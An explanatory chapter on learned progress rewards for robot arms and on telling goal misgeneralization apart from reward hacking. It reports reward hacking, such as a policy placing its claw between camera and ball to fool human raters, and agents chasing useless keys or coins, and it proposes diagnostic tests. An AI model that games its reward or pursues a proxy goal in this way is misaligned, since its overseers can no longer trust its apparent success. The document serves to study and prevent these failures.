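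In their tests, SARM correctly classified 35 of 36 real folding attempts as successes, partial successes or failures, compared with 27 for ReWiND. They then used the scores to train a policy by imitation, giving more weight to parts of the demonstrations where progress rose. Each figure below comes from 12 trials.

| Training data | Successes from a flat shirt | Successes from a crumpled shirt |
|---|---|---|
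| All 200 hours, equal weights | 1 | 0 |
| Only demonstrations under two minutes | 7 | 0 |
| All, weighted by ReWiND | 6 | 3 |
| All, weighted by SARM | 10 | 8 |

A robot that starts with a crumpled shirt has to flatten it well enough to fold. Selecting fast demonstrations helped with folding a flat shirt but not with flattening and folding a crumpled one. The researchers suggest that selecting for speed doesn't pick out the demonstrations in which someone judges well whether the shirt is flat enough. That fits the drawer example, where a preference for speed also spoils the next step. But the robot may have failed to flatten the shirt at all, and we can't tell from the counts which happened. Zhang and colleagues caution more generally that a reward can improve a policy without representing progress accurately.

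### When the plan comes from a language model

SARM's stages come from people. *Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks* (Yong, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) describes VLLR, which instead gets its subgoals from a language model that receives the instruction and a structured description of the rooms and objects. A vision-language model then estimates progress through these subgoals. The robot earns a reward only when this estimate exceeds its previous maximum, so it can't be rewarded twice for the same progress.

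A single false peak can block this reward. Suppose the estimates are 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2 because the model briefly mistakes another object for the target. The robot gets 0.8 for the mistake and then nothing for real progress until the estimate passes 0.9. After the attempt, Yong and colleagues therefore compare each estimate with the median of its neighbours and remove isolated spikes. This filter would not remove a mistake that lasts for many frames.

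They also limit the harm a wrong plan can do by using the progress reward only to train the initial estimate of value, for 200,000 steps out of as many as 50 million. After that, the robot trains on success at the whole task, plus a much smaller reward for confident choices of action. This follows the textbook's advice on where to put hints about method. It also helps with the drawer problem, because an opening too narrow for the gripper leads to fewer successes and so loses value.

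In simulated homes, using progress only for this first phase raised success at finding and picking up an object from 65.2% to 68.0%. A score that also penalizes wasted steps rose more, from 54.7 to 63.8. Adding the confidence reward raised success to 70.7%. The approach still needs a robot that sometimes succeeds, and the starting policy already succeeded in 14% of attempts. The researchers didn't test the approach with deliberately wrong plans.

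### Short subtasks as training for long ones

*Grana* asks whether training on short tasks can help a model score long ones. Given an ordered list of K subtasks, the model selects the unfinished one and estimates its progress p, from 0 to 1. If k subtasks come before it, the overall score is

(k + p) / K

If six of nine subtasks are finished and the seventh is half done, the score is 6.5/9. A completed short task is worth 1/9, so learning from short recordings needn't make the reward peak at the wrong point.

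The researchers trained the model on 200 mostly short tasks, then adapted it to assembling a model aeroplane and a car, using 15 or 100 labelled recordings of each. The earlier training reduced the model's error by 15.8% to 28.3%. With 15 aeroplane recordings, it reduced the typical error from 0.38 to 0.31 of a subtask.

Choosing the wrong subtask causes much more error than misjudging progress within the right one. On the car, without any adaptation, the model selected the right subtask 69% of the time and had a typical error of 1.38 subtasks. When GPT-6 Astra selected the subtask, with 87% accuracy, and the original model still estimated progress within it, the error dropped to 0.49 subtasks. But GPT-6 Astra took 29 seconds per selection, far too slow to score every step of a robot's training.

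Adaptation also teaches the model that when it selects the wrong subtask, it should assign full progress if that subtask is already complete and none if it lies ahead. If the true position is 6.5, selecting the next subtask then gives 7 instead of 7.5, and selecting the previous one gives 6.

The score also assumes that earlier subtasks stay done. If the drawer slides shut while the model is still scoring "take the spoon", the credit for opening it remains. Every completed subtask earns the same 1/K so that a slow but successful step counts as much as a fast one. The definition of "complete" therefore has to exclude a drawer not opened far enough to reach into.

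*Grana* has also helped a robot avoid poor hand-overs between subtasks while it works. In one test, the robot had to mount four wheels on a toy tractor, fasten them with a drill and turn the tractor upright. On its own, the policy finished 2 of 10 assemblies. Some failures began with a tilted wheel or with the robot reaching for the drill before it had mounted a wheel. In a second set of trials, the robot planned ahead whenever progress stalled or the selected subtask skipped forward. A video model predicted the next 1.6 seconds for each of four possible movements, and the robot carried out the one with the highest predicted progress. It finished 9 of 10 assemblies. A wheel that looks properly mounted after 1.6 seconds could still be too crooked for the drill, and only a longer prediction or a score from the drilling skill would reveal that in advance.

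## How this differs from goal misgeneralization, and where the two meet

Most of the failures described so far begin with a faulty reward. Either the score peaks too early, or the laboratory uses a bad rule to turn a good score into reward. But an arm can also learn to open drawers for no purpose when its reward is correct, a failure called *goal misgeneralization*. Suppose the laboratory rewards the arm only for delivering a spoon, and the spoon is in the drawer in every training kitchen. The arm learns to open the drawer, take the spoon and deliver it. In a new kitchen the spoon lies on the counter, and the arm opens the empty drawer anyway.

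### A correct reward and a different goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define goal misgeneralization as a failure in which a policy trained on a reward R still acts capably in an environment unlike the training one, but earns little of R because it appears to optimise some other reward R′. An arm that drops everything in the new kitchen has a capability failure instead. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, apply the idea to learning algorithms in general and stress that it can happen even when the designer's specification is correct.

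Reward hacking requires a faulty reward. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, define it as gaining high reward by exploiting a mismatch between the reward and what the designer wants. In one of their examples, people used feedback to train a policy to grasp a ball with a claw. The policy learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp, and people rewarded it. That policy scored well on its training reward, whereas an arm that opens an empty drawer and never delivers the spoon scores nothing on a reward for delivered spoons. Langosco and colleagues use this difference in score to distinguish reward hacking from goal misgeneralization.

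### Keys and Chests

Langosco and colleagues also built a game in which an agent keeps pursuing a subgoal after it stops being useful, even though the reward is correct. In Keys and Chests, which Matthew Barnett first suggested in 2019, an agent moves through a maze that contains keys and chests. It picks up any key it reaches. Reaching a chest while holding a key opens the chest and uses up the key. The agent is rewarded for each chest it opens, but not for collecting keys.

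The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. Every key could open a chest, so a policy that collected all the keys and visited chests now and then did well. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, which made half the keys useless. The trained agent still took detours to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. The game displays the collected keys in a corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of the episode trying to reach those pictures while a chest stayed shut.

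Langosco and colleagues describe this habit but don't count how often it occurred. They plot the average reward, which is much lower in the test mazes than in the training mazes. But if the test mazes also held fewer chests, they offered less reward, so we can't tell from the gap how much reward the agent lost by collecting useless keys.

A key in this game, like the open drawer in the first tea table, has value but earns no reward. In training, every key could be used to open a chest. In test mazes, the agent keeps collecting keys after it has enough for the remaining chests, when another key has no value. The reward function has no fault to repair, and these detours slightly lower the agent's discounted total reward. With the researchers' discount factor of 0.999, 50 extra steps before the last chest reduce the discounted value of that chest's reward by about 5%. The agent couldn't have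 learned this in training because no training maze had spare keys. Langosco and colleagues suggest that collecting keys was an easy goal to learn because it happens more often than opening chests and, in training, was correlated with it.

*More examples of goal misgeneralization*, a post that accompanies Shah and colleagues' paper, describes a similar game with apples, shields and monsters. Shields mattered most in the training episodes, but over longer periods the agent kept collecting them when it should have turned to apples. According to the post, the agent in early versions ran away from the monsters instead of picking up shields, until the researchers made the monsters faster than the agent. Such games show that a policy can keep pursuing a subgoal after it has stopped being useful, but not how often this happens when nobody has designed the training to produce it.

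Another example in the post uses no reinforcement learning. The researchers wanted a task that a model could solve only by gathering information, hoping it would learn to gather information for its own sake. They showed Gopher, a language model, a few examples and had it evaluate arithmetic expressions, and it asked redundant questions.

### Training where the subgoal is useless

An obvious fix is to include some training levels in which the subgoal doesn't help. Langosco and colleagues tried a version of this in CoinRun, a game in which the agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. When the coin was always at the right-hand end of the training levels, the agent learned to run to the right and mostly ignored the coin when it was elsewhere. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this failure.

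*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when such revealing levels are rarer. Suppose that in 1,000 training kitchens, the spoon is in the drawer in 990 and on the counter in 10. An arm that always goes to the drawer delivers the spoon in 99% of them. Training that stops within one percentage point of the best possible average can therefore produce this arm, which will fail in any home that keeps its spoons on the counter. The paper's first theorem states that a policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere can still meet the training standard if the share of revealing levels is no larger than the shortfall that training tolerates.

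The researchers propose judging the policy by its *regret* instead:

regret = best possible return in a level − the policy's return in that level

The arm's regret is 0 in 990 kitchens and 1 in the other ten. In *minimax regret* training, a second program, the adversary, picks the mix of levels where regret is highest, and the policy learns to minimize that regret. The adversary would give this arm only kitchens with the spoon on the counter. A policy that sees the whole level can in principle be optimal in every level, so the highest regret can reach zero. This implies the second theorem, that a policy within ε of the minimax optimum is also within ε of the best possible return on any mix of the same levels.

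The guarantee is weaker if the policy can't observe everything. When the spoon is in one of two closed drawers, no arm can choose correctly every time. Some regret is unavoidable, and levels where this unavoidable regret is high can draw training away from levels where the arm could have improved.

To test the idea, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built their own version of Keys and Chests. Ordinary levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and revealing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. Ordinary training produced agents that collected too many keys when revealing levels made up less than about 10% of the training set. They compared this with ACCEL, a method that stores the levels with the highest estimated regret, trains on them and edits them to make similar ones. When a program calculated the best possible return in each level exactly, ACCEL avoided the problem at every non-zero share of revealing levels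 they tried, down to 0.001%.

Researchers usually can't calculate the best possible return in a level, so their practical version estimated it as the highest return the agent had achieved there. In a level with only three chests, the agent rarely opens them all by chance, so the estimate is too low and underestimates the regret. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests. It did better than ordinary training in a simpler game in which a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in one corner. There, all the regret-based methods worked with 1% revealing levels, whereas ordinary training again needed about 10%. When the training set contained no revealing levels, ACCEL helped only if its edits could create some.

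Minimax regret training also needs a reward that is reliable in the revealing levels, an assumption that Abdel Sadek and colleagues state. A reward model fitted on short clips may fail in those levels. If it gives full reward for an open drawer, an arm that opens an empty one has zero regret under that model. The adversary would gain nothing by picking the kitchens with the spoon on the counter, and might instead pick kitchens where the drawer sticks, which would make the arm very good at opening drawers.

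### A key that opens nothing

The agent in Keys and Chests formed its habit in the game. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI language model that nobody had trained on their mazes. They gave it a complete map in text and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time.

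In some mazes, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key first. It reached the goal in all 100 runs, and 98.7% of its moves were optimal. With the door removed but the key left in place, the model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17%. 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key, though some would have done so by chance. In another test, the maze had two equally short routes, one of them past a useless key, and the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% when the same maze had no key, a small difference for 100 pairs of runs.

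Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instruction in the prompt didn't always override this. The prompt also explained the symbol for the key, which may have hinted that the key mattered. This is only loosely related to goal misgeneralization, since the experiment involved no reward training and we can't say which earlier training, if any, made keys attractive. The result still suggests that a robot policy built on a pretrained model could be drawn to familiar objects before it receives any reward. The study covers only one model, so we don't know how common this is.

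### A reward model can misgeneralize too

In Keys and Chests, the reward is hand-coded and only the policy is trained. A reward model trained on video can itself learn the wrong rule, matching the label on every training clip but misjudging whole tasks. For example, two rules fit a set of "open the drawer" clips equally well. One gives full reward when the robot has carried out the instruction, and the other when a drawer is open. They give different scores only when the instruction is something like "make a cup of tea", where opening a drawer is at most one step. As with a person's recorded behaviour, the data don't determine which rule is right.

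CoinRun provides a close parallel. The training method used two networks, an *actor* that chooses moves and a *critic* that estimates the value of what is on the screen. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images with and without the coin. The estimates were much higher near the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. A critic isn't a reward model, but it also scores images, and this one had learned to score the wrong thing even though the reward was correct.

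The actor and the critic had learned different things. In a version of the game where the agent could pass through the end wall, the critic's estimate peaked just in front of the wall, but the agent went through it and kept moving right in all 114 cases. A policy doesn't necessarily copy the mistake of the network that scores it, so a laboratory has to test both.

A mistaken reward model can count as either misgeneralization or a faulty reward, depending on whether we mean the reward model's training or the arm's. The reward model was given correct labels but generalized badly. The arm is then trained on a reward that is wrong, so if it stops at the drawer, it is reward hacking. The distinction disappears if the robot uses the reward model to plan. Ngo and colleagues describe a policy in which one network predicts the results of possible actions and another scores those results. If the scoring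 network has a systematic bias, better predictions only make the policy more competent at reaching the wrong goal.

Some faulty rewards involve no misgeneralization, because the laboratory itself introduced the error, either by labelling short clips "make a cup of tea" or by giving the agent a sound value estimate as reward at every step.

### Four combinations, and a test

A laboratory can test whether the fault lies in the learned reward or the policy by making the subgoal, opening the drawer, useless. It puts the spoon on the counter, leaves the drawer shut and empty, and keeps the instruction "bring the spoon to the cup". It then uses the learned reward to score two recordings from this setup, one of an arm that opens the drawer and stops, and one of an arm that picks up the spoon and delivers it. It also runs the trained policy in the same setup.

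| Reward | Policy's goal | Recording that earns more | What the arm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Delivery | Takes the spoon from the counter |
| Right | Wrong | Delivery | Opens the empty drawer |
| Wrong | Right | Open drawer | Takes the spoon from the counter |
| Wrong | Wrong | Open drawer | Opens the empty drawer |

When the reward and the learned goal are both right, the arm has learned to fetch the spoon from wherever it is. If only the goal is wrong, as in Keys and Chests, the arm needs training kitchens in which the drawer doesn't help, and a new reward model would make no difference.

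The arm can pursue the right goal despite a wrong reward if it first learned the whole task from demonstrations and then trained on the faulty score too briefly to change much. A laboratory that looked only at the arm's behavior would conclude that its reward model was sound. With longer training, the arm could then start to stop after opening the drawer instead of completing the delivery.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a badly specified goal can also generalise badly. So when the reward and the arm's learned goal are both wrong, the usual explanation, that the arm learned what was rewarded, may not hold. Suppose the arm is rewarded for opening any drawer, and every drawer in training had a red handle. In a kitchen with a white drawer and a red-handled oven, the arm might open the oven. It would earn no reward for this, even under the faulty specification,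 whereas in plain reward hacking the wrong behaviour earns high reward.

The recordings should go through the laboratory's full reward rule, because a sound model may well score the empty drawer correctly. If the laboratory gives value as reward at every step, the test also needs a recording of an arm that waits with the spoon above the cup, because the other two recordings wouldn't reveal stalling. The laboratory should also score attempts from the original training kitchens. If the model overrates open drawers only in the new kitchen, where the arm never trained, that error can't explain the arm's habit.

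An arm might also open the drawer because it can't lift a spoon from a flat surface, or because it hasn't detected the spoon. Removing the drawer would show whether the arm can do the job. Arghal and colleagues examined a related problem in their language model by training a small network to decode the model's representation of the maze from its internal activity. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were optimal in the decoded maze, so those moves may reflect an error in the model's map rather than in its goal.

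Learned rewards make one part of this diagnosis easier. The companion post by Shah and colleagues discusses InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant that would explain how to rob a grocery store. Whether that was goal misgeneralization depends on how the people who rated its answers would have reacted to a polite refusal. The raters had instructions to put helpfulness first, and the developers guessed that different raters would have scored the harmful answers very differently. A laboratory with a reward model can run it to score the alternative behaviour. To establish that the reward caused a habit, the laboratory can also train a matching policy on a correct reward, as in CriticHack.

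### Is it a goal or a correlated feature?

A sceptic could say that the word "goal" adds nothing here. The network learned that keys or open drawers go along with reward, and it kept acting on that connection after it broke in the new setting. Image classifiers make the same kind of mistake, and Langosco and colleagues acknowledge the resemblance. Some of their evidence supports this plainer description. An agent that tries to pick up the pictures of its own keys seems to be responding to anything that looks like a key, and the actor and critic in CoinRun diverged so much that it is hard to name a single goal for the agent as a whole.

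The objection seems right for a reward model, which takes no actions and makes no plans. Saying that the model gives high scores to open drawers, whatever the instruction, fully describes the fault. It also suggests the remedy, which is training data that gives open drawers low rewards.

If we say a policy has a goal, we also predict that it will find new ways to reach the same result. Langosco and colleagues turned this into a definition by comparing how probable the observed path would be if the agent were heading for some target and if it were following fixed reactions to what is in front of it. They tried this on scripted paths through a 20-by-20 grid. For paths that led from new starting points to the place where the goal used to be, the probability that an agent with a target had produced them was 0.9999. For paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route, it was 0.07.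 Since the researchers wrote the paths themselves, this shows only that the definition can separate clear cases. They also say the calculation quickly becomes impractical in complex environments.

In the kitchen, a rougher version of this test is to move the empty drawer to the other side of the room and put a chair in front of it. If the arm pulls at the air where the drawer used to be, it has memorised a movement. If it reaches around the chair and opens the drawer, it is still true that it learned a correlated feature, but that description wouldn't have led anyone to expect the detour. The behaviour doesn't require anything like a desire, and Langosco and colleagues' definition requires only that the policy appear to optimise another reward.
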